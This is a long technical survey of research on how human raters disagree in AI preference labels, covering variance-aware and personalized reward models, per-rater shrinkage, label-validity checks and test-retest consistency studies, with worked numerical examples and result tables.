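Graded labels let the models detect disagreement moderately better than guessing, without reducing their accuracy. The models predict how a group of raters will split, but not what any individual rater will choose.

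Zhang and colleagues used the last model to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an AI judge. Of the 50 prompts the model ranked as most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and 8 were unclear. The judge favored the complying response in all 21. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such prompts from tests of general ability.

### Why choices alone may not reveal the spread

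The version trained only on choices did worst on accuracy. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, identify a basic problem with such models. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B))

Suppose the means are 2 and 1 and the standard deviations are 0.6 and 0.8. The fraction is 1/√(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so 84% of raters prefer A. If we triple both means and both standard deviations, the fraction is 3/3 = 1 and the prediction is still 84%, so we can't determine the overall scale from choices, no matter how many we collect.

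This ambiguity alone would not change which responses have the widest spread, since all the standard deviations grow together. But many datasets compare each response with only one other, so the model has a single vote share from which to estimate two means and two variances, and it must infer the rest from similar pairs. Graded labels help set the scale because their cutoffs stay at 0.5 and 1.5, so tripling every value would make the model predict many more strong preferences.

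Fang and colleagues instead add two anchor labels for each response, which record whether its value exceeds a low threshold and a high threshold. Let z₁ and z₂ be the normal scores that correspond to the probabilities of exceeding each threshold. Then

standard deviation = (high threshold − low threshold) / (z₁ − z₂)

mean = low threshold + standard deviation × z₁

For example, suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If a response has an 84% chance of exceeding the low threshold and a 16% chance of exceeding the high one, its normal scores are z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1. The response's standard deviation is then 2/2 = 1, and its mean is −1 + 1 = 0. If the chances are instead 69% and 31%, z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is −0.5, so the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

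Preference datasets rarely contain such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them with an existing reward model or an AI judge, setting the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. They trained on four datasets with conflicting labels and tested on two outside benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE-P, rather than on held-out labels from the same raters. The table gives results for the largest model they trained, Llama 3.1 8B, with ranges across three sources of anchors.

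| Training data and benchmark | Ordinary | Mean and variance | With anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, RewardBench | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.7–83.1% |
| MultiPref, PPE-P | 60.4% | 60.9% | 60.5–61.3% |
| HelpSteer2, RewardBench | 87.1% | 88.2% | 87.6–88.8% |
| HelpSteer2, PPE-P | 60.4% | 60.4% | 61.3–61.8% |

The new models may have improved because they learned from a better reward model, rather than because they estimate the spread better. The reward model that supplied one set of anchors scores 93.1% on RewardBench. A fairer comparison would give an ordinary reward model the same extra information.

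The anchors also do not match the theory, which assumes that they reflect the same variation in values as the raters' choices. An outside model that scores each response once supplies only one opinion rather than a range of human opinions. In a simulation where the anchors came from the correct distribution, the method recovered the means and the spreads. Human anchor labels would be a better test, although the spread would still include occasion noise.

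Fang and colleagues also used their reward models to choose among several responses. They got better results, as measured by a separate reward model, when they chose by a cautious value like the one that reduced jailbreaks in distributional preference learning.

### Shared features with personal weights

Barreto and colleagues predict what a particular person would choose. Their model describes each response with a list of numbers, called reward features, that are the same for everyone. Each person has a weight for each feature, and the model scores a response for that person by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results.

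Suppose there are two features, length and formality. Response A has values of 0.9 and 0.2, and response B has 0.3 and 0.6.

| | Score for A | Score for B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 (weights 2 and 1) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 69% |
| Rater 2 (weights −1 and 2) | −0.5 | 0.9 | 20% |

In practice, the model learns its own unnamed features. Developers fit these features and each rater's weights together, using preference labels with rater IDs. To adapt the model to a new person, they keep the features fixed and fit only the weights to that person's labels. The person does not have to explain their tastes, and fitting perhaps 32 weights is far easier than training a separate reward model.

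The main experiments used prompts and responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, but simulated the raters. Each rater liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties, such as length and number of adverbs, and always chose accordingly. The model learned features from 60 raters and then adapted to 500 new ones. With ten labels from each new rater, it predicted 70.5% of their choices on test pairs, compared with 62.6% for a pooled reward model. Fitting personal weights to the pooled model's own features gave only 62.9%, so it was important to distinguish between raters when learning the features.

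The evidence is weaker for raters who also supplied training labels. On new pairs judged by four such simulated raters, the method was right 61.6% of the time, about the same as the 61.5% reported for another personalized model. That comparison doesn't show how much either method gains over pooling.

The simulated raters never changed their minds, so the ceiling for a known rater was 100%, higher than it would be for real people.

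Another test used reward models trained on human labels in place of individual raters. With 50 labels from a new "rater", the method matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. Barreto and colleagues kept only pairs on which at least three of the eight or ten reward models disagreed with the majority, a choice that favors personalization. They expect a larger advantage with real people, because each reward model already averages many people's preferences.

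They also derive a limit on how far a model's average penalty in training can differ from its penalty on new people and pairs. With many raters, the limit is roughly proportional to

√((variance between raters + variance within raters / labels per rater) / number of raters)

These are variances of the model's penalty, but as in a D study, adding new raters helps more than collecting extra labels from the same raters. For a fixed number of labels, the limit is lowest when each rater gives one label, although a developer who wants to estimate a rater's weights still needs several labels from that rater.

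### Shrinking each rater toward the group

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, makes a smaller adjustment. PEBS, short for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, leaves the reward model unchanged and converts its scores to each rater's own scale:

rating = slope × reward model score + offset + noise

A lenient rater has a high offset, and a rater who uses more of the scale has a steeper slope. A few ratings give unreliable estimates of both, so PEBS moves each rater's estimates toward the group average:

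adjusted estimate = w × rater's own estimate + (1 − w) × group average

w = variance between raters / (variance between raters + sampling variance of the rater's own estimate)

The weight w has the same form as a generalizability coefficient in which raters are the objects of measurement. The more reliable a rater's own estimate is, the closer w is to 1.

For PRISM, where people rated responses from 0 to 100, Raj estimated that the offsets have a variance of 115.7 between raters and that the residual standard deviation is 23.5, which gives a residual variance of about 552. The sampling variance of a rater's offset is therefore about 552 divided by the number of ratings from that rater. A rater's scores might, for example, average 20 points higher than the group's line predicts.

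| Ratings from this rater | w | Adjusted offset | Typical error, own estimate | Typical error, adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.39 | 7.7 | 13.6 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 13.5 | 7.4 | 6.1 |
| 60 | 0.93 | 18.5 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

Using the group average for everyone would give a typical error of 10.8. With three ratings per rater, an estimate based only on the rater's own ratings has a larger error, and the adjusted estimate has a smaller error than either. With 60 ratings, the adjustment makes little difference.

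Raj tested PEBS on held-out ratings from 1,394 PRISM participants. The method had already used other ratings from these people, so the gains are for known raters. The typical prediction error was 25.5 points with one line for everyone, 23.7 with a separate line for each rater, and 23.3 with shrinkage. Shrinkage therefore reduced the error by 8.6% compared with one line for everyone. The reduction fell to 5.9% when Raj held out whole conversations. On PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings from 100 people, the reduction was 9.7%.

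These gains would mostly disappear with preference labels. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error on PRISM by 7.5%, but offsets, like any leniency, cancel when a rater chooses between two responses. A positive slope can't change which response scores higher either. Accuracy on pairs was 68.3% with and without PEBS. On MultiPref, where raters compared responses, PEBS reduced the error by only 0.5%, although Raj's formula had predicted an 18% reduction.

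Raj replies that training depends on the size of score differences as well as their order. The logarithmic penalty on held-out pairs was 5.7% lower on average with PEBS, but it hardly changed for the median pair.

Raj also used the corrected scores to relabel preference pairs and then trained new assistants on them with direct preference optimization. For people whose data were not in the training set, accuracy on pairs rose by 8.8 percentage points with one base model (one training run) and 12.9 with another (seven runs). Since the assistants had no personal information about these people, the gain presumably came from better shared training labels.

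### When each rater gives only a few labels

Personalization can lower accuracy if it relies on too few labels. In Barreto and colleagues' simulation, the personalized model needed more than five labels from a new rater to beat the pooled model's accuracy of 62.6%.

| Labels from the new rater | Accuracy of the personalized model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
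| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

Shrinkage is one answer to this objection. On PRISM, a separate line for each rater needed about 20 ratings per person to match the group's line. PEBS did better than the group's line from five ratings, but worse with about three. With exactly correct variances, shrinkage would never do worse than the group average in expectation, so the loss probably comes from errors in estimating the variances. Raj recommends using the group's line until a person has given five ratings. A similar rule could help with reward features, since a new person's weights could start at the group average and move away as labels accumulate.

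Shrinkage can misrepresent raters with unusual tastes. If such a rater gives few labels, the method treats much of their difference from the majority as chance and moves its estimate of their preferences toward the majority's. PEBS made predictions better for 72% of PRISM raters and worse for 28%. Raj suggests checking the effect on minority raters when their views matter to a decision.

### Raters who remain hard to predict

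More labels may not help models predict every rater's labels. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets of people's ratings of text. Perspectivist models try to predict individual people's labels instead of a single correct one. For each rater, the researchers calculated how often other raters labeled the same texts differently, how many texts the rater had skipped and how large the prediction errors were.

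Raters who disagreed more with others were harder to predict. An increase of one standard deviation in disagreement raised the squared error by 2.5% of the squared length of the rating scale. On a 100-point scale, this would turn a typical error of 20 points into about 25.5. How many labels a rater gave had no significant effect. Leaving out any one family of algorithms did not change these results much.

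Lowmanstone and colleagues interpret this as a bias toward people with popular opinions. If they are right, rater-aware models help least with raters who often disagree with the majority, and the case for using the models is strongest for those raters. But some of these raters may be careless, and no model can predict careless answers well. The study has no repeated judgments that would identify the careless raters.

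The result for the number of labels is also compatible with the benefits of extra labels in the other experiments. Lowmanstone and colleagues compared different people in the same dataset, and those who rate more texts may differ in other ways, whereas Barreto and colleagues gave the model more labels from the same simulated people. The 46 datasets contain ratings of single texts rather than choices between responses, so differences in raters' leniency may account for some of the errors.

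### When modeling disagreement does not improve accuracy

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 online posts. Three people labeled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. The researchers trained three versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018. One learned from majority labels and another from soft labels, which record the share of votes for each category. The third had a separate output for each of 106 raters and averaged these outputs to make a prediction.

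| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Output for each rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on all divided posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on posts divided between hateful and offensive | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Average confidence when wrong on those posts | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

Soft labels made the model less confident in its mistakes but did not significantly improve accuracy on posts that divided the raters. The version with an output for each rater was the least overconfident and the least accurate on these posts. Muhumuza and colleagues describe the lower confidence as better calibration. A full test of calibration would also measure the model's confidence when it is right.

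The low accuracy on divided posts is partly unavoidable. Suppose there are only two labels and, for every post, 84% of all potential raters would choose the same one. The majority vote of three raters would then match the more popular label on 99% of posts with a 3–0 vote, but on only 84% of posts with a 2–1 vote. Even a model that always predicted the more popular label would therefore be 15 percentage points less accurate on the divided posts. The gap in the experiment was 22 points for the first two models and 28 for the third.

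Accuracy against a single label per post is also an odd test for a model of disagreement because, unlike the logarithmic penalty, it gives no credit for predicting how raters split. The third model averages its outputs for individual raters, which discards the minority views it may have learned, as Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest testing a method that lets developers choose which groups of raters to give more weight, but HateXplain doesn't include information about raters' backgrounds.

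Muhumuza and colleagues also checked whether careless reading could explain the divided votes. Raters had highlighted the words that justified their labels. On posts divided between hateful and offensive, 58% of the pairs of raters who disagreed shared at least half of their highlighted words. These raters probably saw the same evidence but drew the line between offensive and hateful in different places. Muhumuza and colleagues concede that three labels per post are too few to rule out noise. They recommend collecting labels differently, for example by replacing the choice between hateful and offensive with a graded scale of harm.

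## The case for checking the labels first

Researchers who average labels and those who model disagreement both assume that each label records a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this assumption needs testing first. A rater who has to choose between two responses will choose one, even without a preference. If many labels come from raters with no preference, a pooled reward model averages noise, and a rater-aware one learns preferences that those raters don't have.

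Their argument draws on survey research and psychology. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same policy questions at different times. For many people and many issues, the two sets of answers were almost uncorrelated. Converse called such answers non-attitudes, which people give to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. In 1995, the psychologist Paul Slovic described how people often construct a preference when asked for it, from whatever considerations come to mind. For instance, they may choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected.

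Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found a related effect with text. Wu secretly swapped some of the choices people made when comparing unfamiliar texts, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. This suggests they were only weakly attached to their original choices, though they might still choose the same way if asked again.

### Four kinds of label

Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into four categories. In each example below, one PRISM rater scored the same response to the same prompt more than once, on a scale from 1 to 100.

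| Category | Meaning | Example | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent preference | The rater has no view but must answer | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot, and it depends on what stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Ask more carefully and interpret with caution |
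| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads or misuses the task | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, possibly an unsettled one | A response agreeing with a political statement about insurrection scored 63 and 85 | Use for training |

In the variance decomposition, an absent preference is pure occasion noise. A constructed preference is harder to classify because it may depend on wording. A rater may then give the same answer whenever they see the same text, so the preference would look stable in a simple retest. To detect it, researchers need to vary the wording too, which makes wording another facet.

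### Repeated and reworded items

Ghafouri and colleagues first looked for PRISM raters who had scored similar material at least 15 points apart. They found 136 cases, about 20% of the similar pairs. But the two responses were identical in only 65 of these cases, so in the others the rater may have had a good reason to score them differently. In 44 cases, the same model had also written both responses, and the scores differed by 35 points on average.

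Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as absent preferences, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as genuine. These counts do not show how common each category is, because the sample leaves out everyone who scored consistently, and consistency is the main sign of a genuine preference. The classification also depended partly on content. They assumed that nobody could have a stable preference about a greeting, which helps explain why they classified all 18 cases with generic content as absent preferences. But a rater who scores a greeting 10 and then 100 might have misread the scale.

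The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), for which 100 people scored the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody scored a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for similar prompts and judged three pairs to be equivalent requests in different words.

| Subject of the pair | Average scores | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
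|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

In the most extreme case, a rater gave one reactor prompt 100 and the other 0. But the prompts may not be equivalent. Raters as a group scored them 15 points apart, so some of the individual differences may reflect a shared view that one request is worse.

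The app prompts are better evidence of instability because their averages nearly match. But we can't tell whether the wording changed people's judgments or their scores would have varied as much for identical prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that inattention explains the differences, because the dataset excludes people who failed attention checks and the remaining raters rated clear-cut items sensibly. An experiment that repeated some prompts exactly and reworded others would separate the effect of wording from occasion noise.

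### The inconsistency ratio

To measure inconsistency without repeated items, Ghafouri and colleagues compare a rater's scores on prompts with the same theme, such as child harm or privacy:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / expected variance of equally many randomly chosen scores from that rater

They use only themes in which the rater scored at least five prompts. They interpret a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones.

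Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than the other raters. The correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are systematically more permissive, so averaging everyone's scores makes content look less harmful. They then simulated panels of five raters, counting a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful", and report that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

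Filtering has smaller effects than these figures suggest. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves of the raters, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The detailed results list 17 flipped labels out of 150 (11.3%) with panels of only consistent raters, and another 11 with panels of only inconsistent raters. The reported 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two. Li and colleagues also deliberately chose many borderline prompts, whose majority labels flip easily. Using a random half of the raters would probably flip some labels too, and Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many.

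A bigger problem is that the ratio can make a rater who draws fine distinctions look inconsistent. Li and colleagues had an AI model write 11 versions of each original request, ranging from benign to clearly harmful, and selected the final prompts from these. Prompts on the same theme can therefore differ greatly in harmfulness, and a careful rater should score them differently. In an invented example, two raters would each give exactly the same scores again a month later.

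| | Five child-safety prompts | Five privacy prompts | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each request | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 1.1 |
| Judges by topic | 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0 |

The first rater distinguishes between requests but looks no more consistent than someone answering at random. The second ignores everything except the topic and gets a perfect result. The ratio measures how much a rater's scores depend on the topic, not how stable they are.

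Ghafouri and colleagues' estimates are consistent with this problem. In their statistical model of the ratio, themes account for 51% of the random variation and raters for 11%. We would expect this pattern if some themes contain more varied prompts than others.

The scale may also partly explain the link with strictness. Strict raters have little room to vary their scores in dangerous themes, where they score most prompts close to 100, while harmless themes keep their overall variance high. The filtering results therefore show that different groups of raters produce different labels, but not that the labels left after filtering are more valid. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

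### Agreement and differing readings

Consistency checks also can't detect an error that all raters share. The earlier example had a pair component of 0.30, a stable interaction of 0.28 and occasion noise of 0.40. Suppose 0.10 of the pair component comes from a shared preference for longer answers, regardless of quality. The generalizability coefficient for five raters is still 0.69, but quality accounts for only 0.20/(0.30 + 0.28/5 + 0.40/5) = 46% of the variance in the average score. With 100 raters, the coefficient rises to 0.98, but quality's share rises only to 65%. The decomposition counts the length bias as signal because raters agree on it. Retests don't help, because a rater who always prefers the longer answer is perfectly consistent. Researchers could instead pad some responses without adding content and check whether raters prefer the padded versions.

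Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe a case in which achieving high agreement made the labels less valid. Researchers at UCLA focused on getting people to agree when classifying violence on television, and the resulting labels put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

Consistent raters can also disagree because they interpret "helpful" differently. If a user has just lost a job and asks for help, one rater may prefer the response that explains unemployment benefits, another the most sympathetic response, and a third the one that lists things to do that day. The variance decomposition counts their disagreement as stable rater-by-response interaction, where it looks like a difference in taste, and a rater-aware model would learn it as a difference in taste.

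Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria and testing whether groups respond differently to particular items. They also suggest replacing broad terms with separate questions about qualities such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. Kraus and Kroll warn against defining criteria too narrowly, because rigid definitions can stop raters from using their ordinary understanding of a subjective concept.

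How a rater interprets "helpful" can also reflect what they value. The rater who takes it to mean sympathetic may want sympathy from an assistant, and stricter instructions could make this rater agree with the others without changing what they want. It is more useful to ask raters separately which response is more informative, which is more sympathetic, and which they would rather receive. If they agree on the first two questions but disagree on the third, they have different priorities.

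### The rater-state proposal

Working conditions might also shift many raters' judgments in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (July 2026, revised September) propose this hypothesis in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, where "state" means a rater's mood, attention and emotional regulation during labeling. They suggest that raters under sustained distress may come to favor responses that validate the user's feelings immediately and delay any advice.

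Suppose that 20% of labels come from raters in this state, and that it raises their chance of choosing the more validating response by 15 percentage points. If the responses would otherwise split the vote evenly, the validating one now gets 50% + 0.20 × 15% = 53%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gives it a score advantage of 0.12. In an idealized version of RLHF, training then multiplies the odds of the validating response by

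e^(0.12 / penalty strength)

where the penalty is the one for moving away from the starting assistant. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the odds become 3.3 times as high. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove the shift. Test labels from the same raters would contain it too, so the reward model's accuracy would not reveal the problem.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present an audit framework but have not yet tested the hypothesis. Their numbers are illustrative. Most public evidence about distress among data workers concerns content moderation and safety labeling, not preference labels. One of their five predictions is that raters' preference for validating responses increases with exposure to distressing content, but testing this requires companies' private records. The other four concern the responses of trained models, such as whether the validating style is stronger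 for prompts about grief or loneliness than for neutral ones.

They have also planned a pilot study to check whether their measures of response style are reliable. It would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, an openly available model, on 200 prompts. The pilot can't show whether raters' states affect training, partly because GPT-4o, rather than people, judged the newly generated comparisons used in Tulu 3's preference training.

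### What a filter might discard

Filtering out inconsistent raters may remove genuine minority views. A retest carries less of this risk than reliability weighting because it compares raters' answers with their own earlier answers instead of with the consensus, so raters who consistently disagree with the consensus pass. Ghafouri and colleagues report that demographic, political and psychological traits explain little or none of the variation in the inconsistency ratio. This is some evidence that the filter would not single out a demographic group, but it would still disproportionately remove people who consider the prompts less harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that strict thresholds can exclude valid labels, and recommend reviewing flagged raters and items before removing them.

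Li and colleagues' results suggest that individual ratings contain information worth keeping. They gave 100 of a person's ratings to GPT-4.1 and had it predict that person's other 50. Its average error was 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when they gave it the group's average ratings instead. Some of this gain may come from differences in how strictly people rate, which would cancel out when a person chooses between two options.

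Another objection is that unstable choices can reflect weak preferences. Suppose a rater slightly prefers one response in each pair and chooses it 70% of the time. If the rater labels the same pair twice, the labels match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. Ghafouri and colleagues treat agreement near 50% as a sign that a rater probably has no preferences, and recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater. With 20 repeats, the standard error is 11 percentage points, so the test can't reliably distinguish this rater from one who tosses a coin. Yet a majority vote of five such raters would favor the response they all slightly prefer 84% of the time.

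Ghafouri and colleagues include genuine but unsettled preferences in their fourth category and would keep them for training. However, their formal model assumes that a person with a genuine preference gives the same answer almost every time. They are open to extending existing noise models to inconsistent labels, but argue that averaging would not remove many of the errors because they are systematic.

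This reply is convincing for wording effects and misunderstood tasks, but less so when raters have no preference. If 60% of raters always choose response A and the other 40% choose at random, A still gets 80% of the votes. The random votes narrow the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses but don't change which one scores higher. They could do more harm to a rater-aware model, which might fit a rater's few random votes as if they reflected that rater's taste.

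Ghafouri and colleagues also consider the objection that assistants trained on these labels work well. They reply that the errors may not matter in ordinary use, that models may learn useful patterns despite them, or that evaluations may contain the same errors as the training data. They do not claim to know which explanation is right.

The most basic check is to have raters label some items twice, which is cheap. In Ghafouri and colleagues' example, five raters provide 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, for a total of $5,000. Repeating 5% of the items adds $250. Each repeat comes at least 20 items after the original, preferably in another session. The 500 repeats would estimate average test-retest agreement with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. For an individual rater, with only 100 repeats, the standard error would be about 5 points.

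## How much disagreement comes from lasting differences between raters

The choice among the three views depends heavily on how much disagreement comes from lasting differences between raters and how much from occasion noise. A rater-aware reward model can learn a lasting difference, but developers can only average noise over more labels or reduce it with clearer tasks and better working conditions. Most published studies measure only some of the sources of disagreement, and many concern ratings rather than preference labels.

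### Measured variance components

For *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), eight language models summarized the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences in up to five emojis each, and three Bangla speakers then rated all 2,320 summaries. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analyzes safety judgments of the 1,340 chatbot conversations in the two parts of DICES. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) covers movie recommendations that people gave each other in text chats, rather than AI outputs.

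| Study | Task and scale | Design | Shares of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadab and Sakhawat | Fit of emojis to a sentence, 1 to 5 | 3 raters, every summary once | Rater 29%, rater × sentence 23%, sentence 7%, sentence × AI system 5%, rater × AI system 3%, residual 33% |
| Homan and colleagues | Safety of a conversation, three levels | 252 raters, 60 to 104 per conversation | Rater and conversation together 59%, residual 41% |
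| Müller and colleagues | 18 qualities of a dialogue, 1 to 5 | 117 raters, 4 to 8 per dialogue | Dialogue 12% to 30%, rater and residual the rest |

(The two shares for AI systems in the first row follow from the paper's other figures.)

None of these shares applies directly to preference labels. If the three Bangla speakers had instead compared two summaries of the same sentence, the rater, sentence and rater-by-sentence terms, which account for 59% of the variance in the ratings, would have canceled. About 11% of the remaining variance reflects differences between summaries that the raters agree on, and 9% reflects individual raters' preferences for particular AI systems. The other 80% is the residual, which combines individual raters' lasting preferences for particular summaries with noise. The two can't be separated because nobody rated a summary twice. Lasting differences between raters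 could therefore account for anywhere from 9% to 89% of the variance in such comparisons.

The 9% counts as lasting because it persists across 290 sentences. Part of it seems to come from differences in how much raters favor length. One rater gave 0.33 points more for each additional emoji, another gave 0.09 more, and the third showed no significant preference. Researchers can detect broad tastes like this without repeating any item. But three raters are too few to estimate how much raters in general differ. Claude 3 Haiku ranks first if one of the three raters is left out and last if a different one is left out.

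The residual in the safety study has the same problem. The study may also understate how much raters differ, because Homan and colleagues removed 31 people as unreliable, and one sign of unreliability they used was disagreeing with other raters unusually often.

In the movie study, how much raters agreed depended on the question. The dialogue explained 30% of the variance in ratings of accuracy and satisfaction, but only 12% in ratings of how human the recommender seemed. A simpler model that left out who gave each rating put the dialogue's share at zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. Müller and colleagues attribute the zeros to differences in how strict raters were, but a problem in fitting the simpler model is more likely, because strictness counts as unwanted variance in both calculations. Krippendorff's alpha, which ranged from 0.14 to 0.28, also supports the higher figures.

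### When the same person judges again

The most direct evidence on preferences between AI responses comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026). Participants compared pairs of responses to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. In each pair, one response drew on stored memories about the participant and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

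| First choice | Same side three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

This sample is too small to show that strong preferences are more stable, though it makes sense that they would be. The 15-percentage-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points, or more if some of the ten people were much more consistent than others.

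The overall agreement rate is also lower than it would be with a forced choice. All 75 first choices favored a side, but participants could answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change. In the full dataset, 18% of judgments were ties. If the same share of second answers were ties, and those participants had instead picked a side at random, agreement would have been about 77%.

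Test-retest agreement of 68% to 77% corresponds to a kappa of 0.36 to 0.54, so roughly half or somewhat more of the variance in these choices would be noise. The rest is stable, but we can't tell how much of it other people share, because each participant judged responses to their own questions.

Studies of moral choices have used much larger samples. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the sides and the order of the patients' features randomized each time. On average, people departed from their own most frequent answer 6% of the time on the most stable pair and 20% of the time on the least stable.

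These percentages make people look more consistent than test-retest agreement would. Someone who gives their usual answer 80% of the time will give the same answer on two random occasions only 68% of the time. If the 80% is an average across a few people who waver a lot and others who never do, agreement can be as high as 80%. The least stable pair therefore had a test-retest agreement of roughly 68% to 80%, and the most stable one 89% to 94%. The true figures are slightly lower, because each person gave only six to ten answers, and in a sample that small the most frequent answer looks more dominant than it is. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes earlier, smaller kidney studies in which people changed about 10% to 18% of their answers to controversial cases.

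Some of the change was not random. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and the models' predictions diverged more as the time between sessions increased. Some people also came to rely on fewer features of the patients. A retest after two weeks therefore measures both occasion noise and some real change of mind. A developer might want to treat the two differently, because collecting more labels in the same week would average out the effects of fatigue but would not show what a rater will prefer next month.

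### Comparing people with themselves and with others

*Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* (2024) reports how often raters agreed with each other and with themselves when picking the better of two annotations of cause and effect in a text. There were probably seven raters, judging by the percentages. All of them agreed on 50% of the samples, six agreed on 20%, five on 20% and four on 10%, which gives a pairwise agreement of 79%. Raters were consistent with themselves 90.5% of the time.

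If each side won about half the time, the corresponding kappas would be 0.58 and 0.81. Differences between the pairs would then account for 58% of the variance, lasting differences between raters for 23%, and noise for 19%. Lasting differences would therefore account for slightly more than half of the disagreement between raters. This estimate is rough because the agreement figures are all whole tenths and may come from as few as ten samples. The raters also followed four written rules about which annotation to prefer, so personal taste presumably affected their choices less than it does in most preference labeling.

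*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, November 2026), a paper on how similar AI models' responses have become, also contains both kinds of comparison. Eight people rated pairs of responses for similarity on a five-point scale, first overall and then separately for meaning and form. Each person saw three of their pairs again at least 12 items later, with the sides reversed.

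| | Overall | Meaning | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, identical rating | 16 of 24 | 19 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Same person, within one point | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Two people, within one point | 78.1% | 81.5% | 84.1% |

Two people's ratings of overall similarity differed by at least two points in 21.9% of comparisons, so the average squared difference between two people was at least 0.219 × 4 = 0.88. When the same person rated a pair again, eight of the 24 ratings changed, each by one point, for an average squared difference of 8/24 = 0.33. Noise therefore explains at most 0.33/0.88 = 38% of the disagreement between people. The limits are 28% for ratings of meaning and 39% for ratings of form.

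Lasting differences would then make up most of the disagreement, but there are three reasons for caution. There were only 24 repeats of each kind. Some of the lasting difference is general leniency, which would cancel in a pairwise choice. The repeats also came soon after the originals, so people may have remembered their first rating. The whole task took about an hour, so 12 items could pass in less than ten minutes.

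*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* by Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduces SAGE, which tests whether AI judges give the same verdict when the order of two answers is reversed. For a human baseline, 20 graduate students compared answers to 50 questions. The verdicts for the two orders conflicted on 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from six models of very different ability, and on 33.2% when one model had written all the answers. This human result does not measure consistency, although it resembles a consistency check.

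Feng and colleagues gave the two orders to different students so that no one could rely on memory. The conflicts therefore combine noise, side bias and differences in taste. Even a side bias that everyone shares would add conflicts, because the two students saw the answers in opposite orders.

| Study | Who is compared | Delay | Judgment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Same person | Three days | Preferred response | 68% same side |
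| Qiu and colleagues | Same person | At least 12 items | Similarity, 1 to 5 | 67% to 79% identical |
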